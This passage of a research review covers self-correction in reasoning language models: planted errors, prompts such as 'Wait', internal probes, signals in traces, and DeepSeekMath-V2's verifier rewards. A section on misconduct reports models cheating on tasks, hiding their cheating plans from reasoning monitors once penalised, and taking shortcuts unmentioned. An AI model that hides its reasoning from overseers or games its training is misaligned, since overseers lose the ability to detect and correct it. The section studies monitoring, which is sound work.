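For most of these models, adding one word worked nearly as well as reasoning training. One exception to the general result was R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which still had a blind spot of 49% on the trivial questions, although it had almost none on the harder problems.

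### The label on the text

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether the blind spot depends on how a claim is labelled in the conversation. They planted a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, among a model's thoughts and asked it to check its reasoning. In other versions, they also repeated the statement in a user's message, in a tool's output, or in a block marked as memory. They counted a success only if the model identified the statement as wrong.

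Repeating the false statement under an outside label raised the success rate by 23 to 93 points in ten of twelve combinations of model and task. Llama-3.3-70B rejected none of 30 false statements in logic puzzles when they appeared only in its own thoughts, but rejected 28 when they also appeared in a user's message. The repetition itself was not the main cause, since a second copy in the model's own thoughts raised the rate by only 6.7 points in a test on Qwen2.5-72B.

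The accuracy of the final answers hardly changed, however, because the models often recalculated the right result without mentioning the false statement. Chen and colleagues conclude that chat models can check such a claim but have not learned to reject one in their own thoughts. This is hard to reconcile with another of their tests, in which Qwen2.5-72B's final answer adopted the planted claim about 83% of the time when it came from the model's own thoughts and at most 3.3% when it came from outside.

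Each combination had only 30 problems, chosen because the model had failed to flag the error without an audit. The reasoning models tested had less room to improve. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b already rejected 76.7% of the statements when they appeared among its own thoughts, and DeepSeek-R1 rejected all of them under every label, though each label had only 10 to 13 trials.

Tsui found signs of the same distinction in the internal activity of two small models. He measured how this activity differed between an error in the model's own output and the same error in a user's message, then subtracted that difference as the model continued from its own error. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on word problems rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. Adding "Wait" hardly shifted the activity along this direction, so "Wait" must work in some other way.

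In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) offer a mathematical theory of the blind spot. They use a number, ρ, to describe how a small disturbance in a model's internal state grows or shrinks as the model writes, and argue that the blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1. Under this theory, a word like "Wait" should restore correction if its relative effect on the internal state exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

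The theory fails even under its own assumptions. When ρ is above 1, its threshold is negative, so any word would exceed it. The theorem also requires the effect to be above the threshold, but the proof derives that it must be below.

### Unhelpful thoughts

The errors Tsui planted are mostly single wrong steps or answers. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, planted whole passages of bad reasoning in the chains of thought of five R1-Distill models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The questions covered mathematics, science and programming. One was to find p(8), where p is a polynomial of degree 5 with p(n) = n/(n² − 1) for n = 2 to 7, and the answer is 3/56.

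| Kind of thought | What the passage contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | Rambling with no content | "I know the answer to this" |
| Irrelevant | Reasoning about an unrelated question | A question about photosynthesis |
| Misdirecting | Reasoning about a slightly altered question | Finding p(6) for a polynomial of degree 3 |
| Incorrect | A faulty solution to the right question | p(8) = 1/9 |

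Yang and colleagues first showed the models each passage and asked whether it was useful, with a separate instruction for each kind of passage. Most models recognised uninformative and irrelevant passages with high accuracy but did somewhat worse on misdirecting ones. They were poor at recognising incorrect reasoning, though much better at solving the same questions from scratch. They were also far better at approving correct solutions than at rejecting incorrect ones.

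The test made incorrect reasoning especially hard to spot. The instructions barred the models from solving the question themselves, which ruled out the obvious way of checking an answer.

Next, the experimenters put the same passages at the start of the models' own traces and let the models continue from there. Without a planted passage, every model's average accuracy was above 70%. All four kinds of passage lowered it, and in the worst case a model lost 92% of its original accuracy, which would take a model from 75% to 6%. Irrelevant passages were among the most damaging, although they were among the easiest to recognise.

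Larger models recovered less well than smaller ones when the planted passage was only the first tenth of an irrelevant thought. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.3 times as high as the 70-billion one, and two other families of reasoning models showed a similar pattern.

Yang and colleagues read 30 of the largest model's failures on these short passages. In 28, the model continued with the irrelevant question. In 29, it rechecked its work at least once, but only a step within the reasoning it was already following. But in 16 of 30 successes, it identified the question it was working on as the wrong one.

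Telling the models in advance that their thoughts might contain mistakes changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 points. Ending the planted passage with "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points after incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts and by 2 to 13 points after the others. Even so, accuracy after incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts reached at most about half of what the models had achieved without them.

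### One bad step in a good trace

Models recover much better when they have written most of the trace themselves. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, object that Yang and colleagues' passages are unrelated to the model's own reasoning and are more like an attack. They took correct traces by nine open reasoning models, cut them at five points, and in most versions altered or added a single step. The changes included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters and the opening of an unrelated thought. Each model then continued its own trace eight times.

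A model passed a problem if at least five of the eight continuations were right. With the change placed 30% of the way through the reasoning, QwQ-32B passed 99.3% of mathematics problems, R1-Distill-Llama-8B passed 94.0%, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, passed 65.3%. Larger models generally recovered better from these changes but worse from short irrelevant thoughts.

von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already solved, and the sound steps before the change remained in place. Both make recovery easier. Some of the planted errors may also have been harmless. In one problem, writing a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a number 12 less than nine times the original. The published example of a "wrong" step for this problem restates that condition correctly.

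They also looked at what the models wrote next. In an undisturbed trace, about 15% of sentences express doubt. The share jumped after a planted change and returned to normal within about five sentences. When another model reworded the trace so far without changing its meaning, only about 8% of the following sentences expressed doubt, most models' traces became much shorter, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change. Yoon and colleagues similarly found that removing doubt and alternatives from a trace made a model's confidence less accurate.

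Adding "Wait" after a wrong step or a false fact raised the pass rate on logic problems by only about one point, because the models already recovered from most of these errors without it. Adding it after the start of an unrelated thought raised the rate by 7 to 21 points. Adding "Wait" therefore seems most useful when the model's reasoning has strayed from the question.

### Recovery that the trace does not show

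*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* reported that R1-family models often gave the right final answer while leaving a planted error uncorrected in the trace. In one example, GPT-5 had inserted 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning for a word problem. R1-Distill-32B's trace ended at $20, but its final answer was the correct $18.

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* attributes this recovery to a hidden ability to detect errors. The effect also appeared on newly written problems, which counts against the models having memorised the answers. It persisted when the experimenters hid the question, which counts against the models having ignored the trace and solved the problem again. Neither result rules out a simpler explanation. A model that rereads the numbers in the trace and adds 3 and 4 correctly will reach the right answer without detecting the error.

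The experimenters then compared internal activity as the models wrote right answers after faulty traces and after sound ones. They call the average difference the critique vector. In the larger model, the words it makes most likely include "Wait" and "however". Adding the vector raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on word problems with planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, while subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. On ProcessBench, a collection of solutions in which people have marked the first error, adding the vector improved the detection of wrong steps by about five points.

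The gains on ordinary problems were small and uncertain. Qwen3-4B had the largest gain on GSM8K, from 57.7% to 62.9%, but elsewhere the same paper reports the model's accuracy on that benchmark as 96%.

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar signal in reasoning with no planted errors. A simple classifier of the models' internal activity distinguished right traces from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.95. The models' stated confidence hardly differed, averaging 4.87 out of 5 for right traces and 4.55 for wrong ones. Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using the signal to correct the errors, including steering, and all four failed.

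The signal may reflect how hard the problem is as much as detection of a mistake. The classifier already scored 0.79 at the first reasoning step, when many traces would not yet have contained an error. If the model encodes only that a problem is hard, and not which step is wrong, the signal would be little help in correcting the mistake.

### Planted mistakes and natural ones

All these experiments face the objection that planted text is unlike a model's own mistakes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, which alters reasoning steps to measure their effect on the answer, acknowledges that its changes "are not naturalistic". Models can sometimes detect planted text. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that identified possible tampering because spaces were missing after punctuation marks. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) finds that trained chat models have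 an internal signal that prefilled text is not their own, and warns that what they do after such text differs from their natural behaviour.

Planting text that the model did not write could distort the results in either direction. If the model detects that the text is not its own, it may be quicker to question it, as with errors in a user's message. But the text may also put the model in an unfamiliar state in which its usual checking works less well.

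A larger problem is that planted errors are easier to correct than errors models make themselves. Tsui also collected errors that small models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them in the user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of these. The table compares these rates with those for the other errors, which were also presented in the user's message.

| Source of the error | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
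|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, in school word problems | 65.2% | 89.5% |
| Other language models, in harder problems | 18.1% | 57.6% |
| The model itself, in ProcessBench | 9.9% | 6.4% |

The problems differ between the rows, and ProcessBench includes olympiad questions. Even without ProcessBench's two hardest parts, the two models corrected only about 12% of their own errors. Experimenters can plant an error in a problem that the model would otherwise solve, whereas natural errors occur on problems that the model has just failed.

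Tsui therefore treats the 64.5% as a property of the controlled test, not an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in use. Planting errors shows that models can fail to correct a mistake even when they have the knowledge to do so. Judging by the rates for errors shown in a user's message, removing the blind spot entirely would fix only about one in ten of these models' own mistakes.

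The critique-vector experiments support the same conclusion. The paper reports that when R1-family models' own reasoning reached a wrong conclusion on GSM8K, their final answer was right in only about 7–11% of cases. With planted errors on the same kind of problem, more than half of all cases were silent recoveries, where the reasoning reached a wrong conclusion but the final answer was right.

A model that knows where its error is may still fail to correct it. Four open chat models solved fewer than 40% of problems after learning where their error was, according to *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026). *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. It proposes that stronger models make fewer shallow errors, so the errors that remain are deeper and harder to fix.

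The closest evidence for 2026 models comes from failed puzzle attempts by Kimi K3 and two Qwen3.8 models in *TuringSpace*, where the wrong beliefs were the models' own rather than planted. The reasoning text contained at least one challenge to the wrong belief in 89.4% of these attempts, but the models abandoned the belief by the end in only 7.5%. The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out any attempts in which questioning a wrong belief led to success.

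## Reading the reasoning text to detect errors

A person or a second model reading one of those failed puzzle attempts might give more weight to the doubts in the text than the solver did. This would help detect errors only if doubts and corrections are distributed differently in traces with wrong answers than in traces with right ones.

### Self-corrections and doubts

In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to mark which of nine behaviours appeared in each of 15,282 traces. The traces came from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, eight of them reasoning models. The six benchmarks covered mathematics, logic, general knowledge and questions about images.

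Three of the behaviours were much more common in the reasoning models. These models corrected themselves in 21–55% of their traces, depending on the benchmark, compared with 3–15% for the other models. They tested alternatives in 22–52% of traces, compared with 4–18%, and expressed doubt in 25–85%, compared with 4–28%. In OLMo-3, the gap existed before any reinforcement learning. The version trained to imitate reasoning traces corrected itself in 34.5% of its traces, compared with 1.0% for the version trained to imitate ordinary answers.

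The table shows how often five of the behaviours appeared in the reasoning models' traces on the text benchmarks. The last column is the first percentage divided by the second, and this ratio is the factor in the odds rule for rechecks.

| Behaviour | Right-answer traces | Wrong-answer traces | Odds of being right multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence matches the strength of the reasoning | 82.0% | 1.0% | 82 |
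| Uses suitable knowledge of the subject | 94.4% | 18.5% | 5.1 |
| Corrects an earlier claim | 46.6% | 29.7% | 1.6 |
| Tests alternatives | 34.5% | 33.9% | 1.0 |
| Expresses doubt | 34.9% | 49.7% | 0.7 |

These models were right about 62% of the time. A reader can raise that estimate to about 72% after seeing a self-correction and should lower it to about 54% after seeing an expression of doubt. Both are weak evidence of whether an answer is right. Nyandwi and colleagues conclude that training has increased the behaviours that look like careful thought rather than those most closely tied to right answers.

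The factor of 82 is much less useful than it looks, because GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it judged whether a model's confidence matched its reasoning. Under the definition it used, a model that reasons badly but expresses uncertainty is well matched. Half of the wrong-answer traces expressed doubt, yet GPT-4o counted only 1% as well matched. Some of the others may have ended confidently, but the label probably depends heavily on whether the answer was right, so a reader who doesn't know the answer couldn't apply it in the same way.

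Nyandwi and colleagues reply that GPT-4o also withheld the label from nearly all lucky guesses, meaning right answers reached through faulty reasoning. This is evidence that the label reflects the quality of the reasoning as well as the answer. But GPT-4o also decided which answers were lucky guesses, so the two judgements are not independent.

Harder questions produce more doubt and more wrong answers, so the researchers also compared eight attempts by the same model at each of 250 MATH-500 problems. For the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, attempts that expressed doubt were only 0.6 percentage points more accurate than other attempts at the same problem. Attempts that contained self-correction were 26.7 points more accurate, a larger difference than in the earlier comparison.

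This seems to contradict d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, who found that attempts with a change of strategy were less accurate than other attempts at the same problem. But they counted only changes of strategy, whereas self-correction also includes fixing arithmetic mistakes. GPT-4o may also have been more likely to call a revision a correction when its input showed that the revision had led to the right answer.

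Self-correction can help only when a trace contains an error. Among traces in which GPT-4o found at least one fault, those with a self-correction were 39 points more likely to end in the right answer. The link between self-correction and accuracy weakens in larger models. On a benchmark of mathematical questions about images, traces with self-correction were 30.0 points more accurate than those without it for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, but only 5.9 points more accurate for the 32-billion-parameter models. For seven leading models on GPQA, responses with self-correction were 14.1 points more accurate than those without it, and responses expressing doubt were 23.2 points less accurate than those that didn't, though GPT-4o assessed only the models' visible answers.

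When the researchers told Qwen3-4B to express doubt at every step, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.2% on MATH-500 and from 58.4% to 46.3% on a set of university-level mathematics questions. The model expressed doubt in nearly every trace, but this did not improve its checking.

### Backtracking and loops

A reader could also look at when and how often a model backtracks. In *The Tell-Tale Trace*, Sourav and Balwani (2026) tested this on logic puzzles that ask whether some choice of true and false values meets every condition on a list. For example, "A or B" and "not A, or B" can both hold if B is true, but "A" and "not A" can't both hold. A separate program found the correct answer to every puzzle, and another labeled each sentence in a trace by its role, such as checking or backtracking.

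Sourav and Balwani's main comparison used 105 cases in which Llama3-8B failed a puzzle that Qwen3-14B solved. Llama's incorrect traces were shorter and more repetitive than Qwen's correct ones, and 61% of their sentences were checks, compared with 49% of Qwen's. They call this pattern "premature verification collapse", in which a model settles into repetitive checking before it has explored enough.

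Different models have different writing habits, however, and the pattern changes when each model is compared with itself on the same puzzles.

| Model | Backtracking, wrong traces | Backtracking, right traces | Checking, wrong traces | Checking, right traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 3.9% | 2.1% | 59.7% | 62.7% |
| Llama3-70B | 1.8% | 0.6% | 63.4% | 65.6% |
| OLMo2-13B | 3.2% | 0.9% | 72.8% | 79.9% |

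All three models checked their work slightly less in wrong traces, the reverse of the main comparison, though the difference is statistically clear only for OLMo2. Wrong traces also contain more backtracking, and this is the only sign of error that is clear for all three models. But Llama3-8B's traces average about 41 sentences, with about 1.6 backtracking sentences in a wrong trace and 0.8 in a right one, which is too small a difference to judge a single trace by.

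Sourav and Balwani combined several such signs into an early-warning detector. It flagged 80.2% of Llama3-8B's incorrect traces before the final answer, typically 23 sentences ahead, but only 35.7% of Llama3-70B's. They don't report how many correct traces it flagged, so the 80.2% could come from a good detector or from one that flags most traces.

Reading the traces for the method used was more informative than counting sentences. When a puzzle had no solution, Llama3-70B usually claimed that it had one. Its traces showed it trying candidate solutions, which can never prove that none exists. When researchers told it that the puzzle might be impossible and asked it to split the problem into cases and look for contradictions, accuracy rose from 13.3% to 85.0%. Just asking it to try again gave 10.0%. But every puzzle in this test was impossible, so a model that always answered "impossible"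 would have scored 100%. The test also didn't measure how often the same prompt would turn right answers to solvable puzzles into wrong ones.

Looping shows a larger difference in models with full reasoning training. In *TRACES*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) labelled the steps of traces on 1,000 competition problems. They counted a loop each time a model went from checking or concluding back to restating the problem or recalling definitions, and then checked again.

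| Model | Loops per right trace | Loops per wrong trace |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.8 | 9.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.7 | 13.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 6.4 | 15.9 |

Problem difficulty probably explains much of the gap in looping between wrong and right traces. Of R1-Distill-Llama-8B's wrong traces, 59% came from the hardest of the five levels, compared with 26% of its right ones. Harder problems also tend to produce longer traces, which leave more room for loops. Wang and colleagues' counts of abandoned approaches had the same weakness, and Belkhiter and colleagues did not compare right and wrong attempts at the same problem. Loop counts also vary so much that many right traces loop more than the average wrong one.

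One system, designed to save tokens, stops a model when its steps shift from constructing an answer to evaluating one. In traces that ended correctly, this shift tended to follow the first appearance of the right answer. But a model can shift just as readily after reaching a wrong answer, so the shift shows only that it has a candidate answer. With the mildest of the main settings, stopping R1-Distill-Qwen-14B at the shift lowered its accuracy on 60 AIME problems from 48.3% to 41.7%.

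### How people and models read flawed reasoning

Following the argument to look for a flaw is a more careful way to read than counting words and steps. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people do this. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step explanation, and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. They said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

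The researchers planted one error in most of the explanations. Each error was an omission, which left out a necessary premise or step; a contradiction, which conflicted with something else in the explanation; or a hallucination, which added a detail that was in neither the picture nor the description. The last column shows how informative it is when a reader finds no error.

| Explanation | Readers who reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) | Odds of being sound multiplied by, if the reader reports no error |
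|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 | – |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 | 1.4 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 | 2.7 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 | 2.5 |

Readers missed about 60% of the omissions and a third of the other errors. When they missed an error, their ratings were close to the ratings for sound explanations, and their average trust was 3.12, compared with 1.99 when they noticed one. People who agreed with the verdict were less likely to report an error. This doesn't show that agreement made them careless, because noticing an error can also reduce agreement.

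Readers reported errors in 50.4% of explanations with hedged wording such as "might" and "perhaps", and in 40.5% of those with confident wording such as "without doubt". Their stated trust hardly differed between the two. The explanations contained no rechecks, so the study did not test whether "let me verify that" has the same effect as "without doubt". If it does, a recheck that confirms an answer without providing evidence could make readers less likely to find an error.

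Like people, six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had trouble detecting omissions. They detected 70–94% of the contradictions and 50–88% of the hallucinations, but only 30–68% of the omissions. Repeating the question didn't solve the problem. In a test with five attempts per explanation, the checking model caught every contradiction on every attempt, but when the error was an omission, it missed 58% of them on all five attempts.

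Park and colleagues explain that readers can see a contradiction or an invented detail in the text, but to notice an omission they have to work out what the argument needs and realise that it is missing. People also fill in missing steps without realising it, as they do in ordinary conversation. Some of the deliberately omitted steps may have been too obvious to need stating, in which case the readers who accepted the reasoning without them made no mistake.

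The checking model detected far more omissions when the prompt told it what to look for. Asked a general question about errors, it detected 31% of omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 20%. When the prompt described the types of error, detection rose to 79% with the same false-alarm rate. A prompt aimed only at omissions raised detection to 90%, but the model then also flagged half of the sound explanations. The paper is inconsistent about which of these prompts produced the range of 30–68% for the six models.

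These were short explanations of moral judgements, where readers can disagree about which steps are necessary. Mathematical proofs have stricter standards, but many of their errors are also omissions. For example, Flash-Thinking's olympiad proof left out cases. The model approved the proof, and a reader who only checked each line would have done the same.

### Confidence in the text and signals inside the model

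Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) were more hopeful about expressed doubt. In *On the Self-Awareness of Large Reasoning Models' Capability Boundaries*, they counted confident phrases such as "I think it's correct" and doubtful ones such as "I'm not 100% sure" in traces from four open reasoning models on competition problems. The final answer was wrong in every case where doubtful phrases outweighed confident ones, and right in 80–98% of cases, depending on the model, when confident phrases outweighed doubtful ones.

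Neither figure is a detection rate, meaning the share of wrong answers that a reader would catch. Suppose that a model gets 80 of 100 problems right, and that doubt outweighs confidence in only two traces, both wrong. All the doubtful answers are then wrong and 82% of the confident ones are right, but a reader who relied on tone would miss 18 of the 20 errors. The real detection rate was probably higher than the 10% in this example, because wrong traces did contain more doubt than confidence on average. The measure also differs from that of Nyandwi and colleagues, who counted a trace as doubtful if it expressed any doubt at all. The balance between doubt and confidence may be more informative.

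The balance also separated solvable from unsolvable problems after as little as 2% of the trace in one model. Few traces would contain the decisive mistake by then, so the phrases must at least partly reflect how hard the problem is for the model. The balance could help a developer decide when to stop an attempt that is likely to fail, but a reader couldn't use it to find the wrong step.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to predict whether the model would answer correctly. Using the activity at the last word of the question, before the model had written anything, the probe was right 97–99% of the time.

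This is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had added two benchmarks of very different difficulty to make the contrast clearer. The models answered over 90% of the questions in GSM8K correctly and under 10% of those in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions. On these two benchmarks, a probe could be right more than 90% of the time just by recognising which one a question came from. There is some evidence that the probe captured finer differences in difficulty. Among the problems the models solved, those closest to the probe's dividing line took 1.5 to 2 times as many tokens.

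Probing a model partway through its reasoning is a better test of error detection. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) trained a probe to predict whether each intermediate answer was correct. The probe was accurate and well calibrated, and could often predict whether an answer would be right before the model had finished writing it. Stopping the reasoning once the probe rated an answer as likely correct saved 24% of the tokens without lowering accuracy. The paper concludes that the models hold information about correctness that they don't fully use.

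Yuan and colleagues' results support part of that conclusion. Their classifier also separated right traces from wrong ones far better than the models' stated confidence did, but all their attempts to use it to correct errors failed. The two findings are compatible, because deciding when to stop requires only judging whether the answer is right, while correcting it requires knowing what went wrong. A probe also needs access to the model's internal activity, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Most users of a commercial model see only its answer and perhaps a summary of its trace.

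### Honest mistakes and misconduct

Much of the interest in reading traces comes from the fear of misconduct, such as a model cheating on a task or working against its instructions. Korbak and colleagues base their case for monitoring on the limited amount of computation a model can do for each word it writes. On a long enough problem, the model has to write down intermediate results to use them later. If a harmful plan needs that much reasoning, at least part of the plan should appear in the text. Models also often write down their intentions when they don't have to. Korbak and colleagues accept that monitoring will miss some misconduct and propose it as an addition to other safeguards.

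That argument doesn't apply in the same way to honest mistakes, because a model that has overlooked a case has no thought about that case to write down. Fable 5's transcript included its plan to cheat by rerunning its training until it got lucky, so a monitor could have caught the plan without knowing how to improve a language model. Flash-Thinking's proof contained no statement of its error, so a reader had to understand the mathematics to find it.

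A weaker model can be a useful monitor because recognising a stated plan to cheat is usually easier than solving the task. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) showed that GPT-4o could detect cheating by stronger reasoning models by reading their reasoning traces. But finding an honest mistake can be as hard as solving the task, so good results on misconduct are little reason to expect a monitor to catch wrong proofs.

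Baker and colleagues also warned that training a model on its written reasoning could make the text look better while revealing less. In their experiments, a model penalised for stating plans to cheat learned to hide those plans and went on cheating. Google described a similar effect in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, it accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning for shortcuts. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the shortcuts it discussed would have suggested a large improvement. Google cites the incident as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

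The incident does not imply that models fake the rechecks in ordinary traces. The penalty applied to text about shortcuts, and rewarding only the final answer puts no comparable pressure on a model to hide its doubts or invent checks. The model also need not have intended to deceive anyone, because if attempts that mention a shortcut score lower than attempts that take one silently, training will make the silent ones more common.

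Rewarding checks for how they read may be risky. Nyandwi and colleagues recommend rewarding behaviours such as well-matched confidence and the use of evidence, and other developers might reward rechecks or penalise long ones. A model could satisfy any of these criteria by changing its wording. Google counted the unmentioned shortcuts, so it must have had a way to identify them without relying on the model's admissions. A developer who trains on the text of rechecks would need a similar independent measure, such as how many wrong answers the rechecks correct and how many right answers they make wrong.

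## Training models to verify their own proofs

To reward good checking, a developer has to know whether the flaws a check reports are real. DeepSeek trained a system to judge this for mathematical proofs, and its results are the strongest evidence that training can make self-verification useful. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a generator writes proofs, a verifier grades them, and a meta-verifier grades the verifier's reports.

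They started from a failure much like the one at the 2025 olympiad. When they asked a generator without this training to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. It could repair flaws that the verifier pointed out, so its main weakness was in judging its own work. They do not report how often it wrongly called a proof correct.

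### Marking the proof and marking the marker

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, and lists any flaws. It then scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors or missing details, or 0 if it has a fatal error or a critical gap. For the first round of training, DeepSeek's team collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier model write proofs, and asked mathematics experts to score a sample of them. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the experts' score.

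This reward gave full marks to a verifier that correctly scored a bad proof 0, even if the flaw it described did not exist. The experts therefore scored some of the verifier's reports too, and the team trained the meta-verifier to do the same, judging whether the reported flaws are real and whether they justify the score. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's mark, so an invented flaw could reduce the reward to zero even when the score was correct.

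The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier supplied both the training reward and these quality marks, so part of the rise may reflect reports written to suit it.

The team could automate the marking of new proofs because confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one. The verifier examined each proof several times, and the meta-verifier voted on every report of a flaw. If it upheld enough of the reports with the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it upheld no report of a flaw, the proof received a 1. This procedure replaced human marking in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues write that the labels agreed well with expert judgement but give no rate of agreement. If the verifier never notices the flaw in a proof, the proof receives a 1, and the next verifier learns to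 accept that flaw.

### A reward for admitting a flaw

The generator learned to follow each proof with an assessment in the verifier's format. If the output is in the correct format, its reward is:

reward = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's score for its own proof, and m is the meta-verifier's mark for the generator's assessment. Suppose the generator writes a proof with a fatal gap, so s is 0. If it scores the proof as perfect, s′ is 1 and the reward is 0. If it scores the proof 0 and describes the gap accurately, m is 1 and the reward is 0.24.

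| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Mark for the assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | any | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 at most | 0.50 at most |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0 | any | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Admitting that a proof is flawed is therefore rewarded more than falsely claiming it is correct, but a correct proof is rewarded far more than either, so training does not encourage the generator to give up.

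The formula rewards correct verdicts rather than calibrated ones. Suppose a proof has a 60% chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0, and every assessment is well written. Claiming a perfect proof adds 0.24 × 0.6 = 0.144 on average, while claiming a 0 adds 0.24 × 0.4 = 0.096 and claiming 0.5 adds 0.12. A generator that is 60% sure therefore does best to claim full marks. The break-even point is 50%, as in the third round of First Proof. The squared penalty in CALIBER would instead favour stating 60%.

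Honesty here is also measured by agreement with the verifier. If the generator detects a gap that the verifier misses, scoring its own proof 0 lowers its reward from 1.00 to 0.76.

### Repeated refinement and the contest results

A hard proof may not fit into one attempt, even with a limit of 128,000 tokens, so the generator receives its previous proof and assessment and tries again until it gives its proof full marks or has made eight attempts. On 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the verifier's average score for the final proofs rose with the number of attempts allowed. When the generator used its own scores to choose the best of 32 proofs for each problem, the verifier scored its choices clearly higher than the average proof. This shows that the generator had learned to score proofs similarly to the verifier.

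The contest results are better evidence because human experts marked the proofs. The team used a much larger search for the contest problems, with the final generator doing all the writing and checking. It wrote 64 proofs for each problem and checked each proof 64 times, or 4,096 checks per problem before any revision. It then paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight reports from the checks, favouring those that found flaws, and wrote a new proof from each proof-report pair. This continued until a proof passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds.

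The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO and four of six at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit for a fifth. Both scores were at gold-medal level. On the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90.

The proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks. For the other problems, Shao and colleagues report that the generator typically identified the real flaws in its proofs. Earlier models rarely corrected their own mistakes on problems they had failed to solve. But this result covers only four of the 24 contest problems, and "typically" is too vague to give a detection rate. The prompt may also have helped, because it included a warning that cheating would be penalized and that presenting a wrong solution as correct was the worst possible response.

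*AdvancedMathBench* (2026), by another team, describes a verifier trained in a similar way, with marks from a meta-verifier. The verifier is built on an open model with 35 billion parameters. It checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. On proofs kept out of training, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 82.1, well above that of GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning effort.

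### Practising only on verification

DeepSeek trained one model both to write proofs and to check them, so its results don't show what practice at checking does by itself. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained the two skills separately. They trained three small chat models from the Qwen2.5 family for 1,000 steps each, using reinforcement learning. One version of each model earned rewards for solving mathematics problems. The other was given a problem and one of its own answers, and earned a reward for correctly judging whether the answer was right. Half of the answers in each batch were right, so approving every answer would earn the reward only half the time.

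The table gives averages over six sets of mathematics problems. In this test, both versions had to solve the problems.

| Model | Accuracy after training to solve | Accuracy after training to check | Tokens after training to solve | Tokens after training to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

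Models trained only to check answers solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, and produced less text. This is probably because a model can check an answer by solving the problem again and comparing results, so training it to check answers also partly trains it to solve problems.

However, training the smallest model to solve problems raised its MATH-500 score by only two points, so matching that gain was not difficult. With a majority vote over many answers to each problem, the model scored 52.2% before training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to check.

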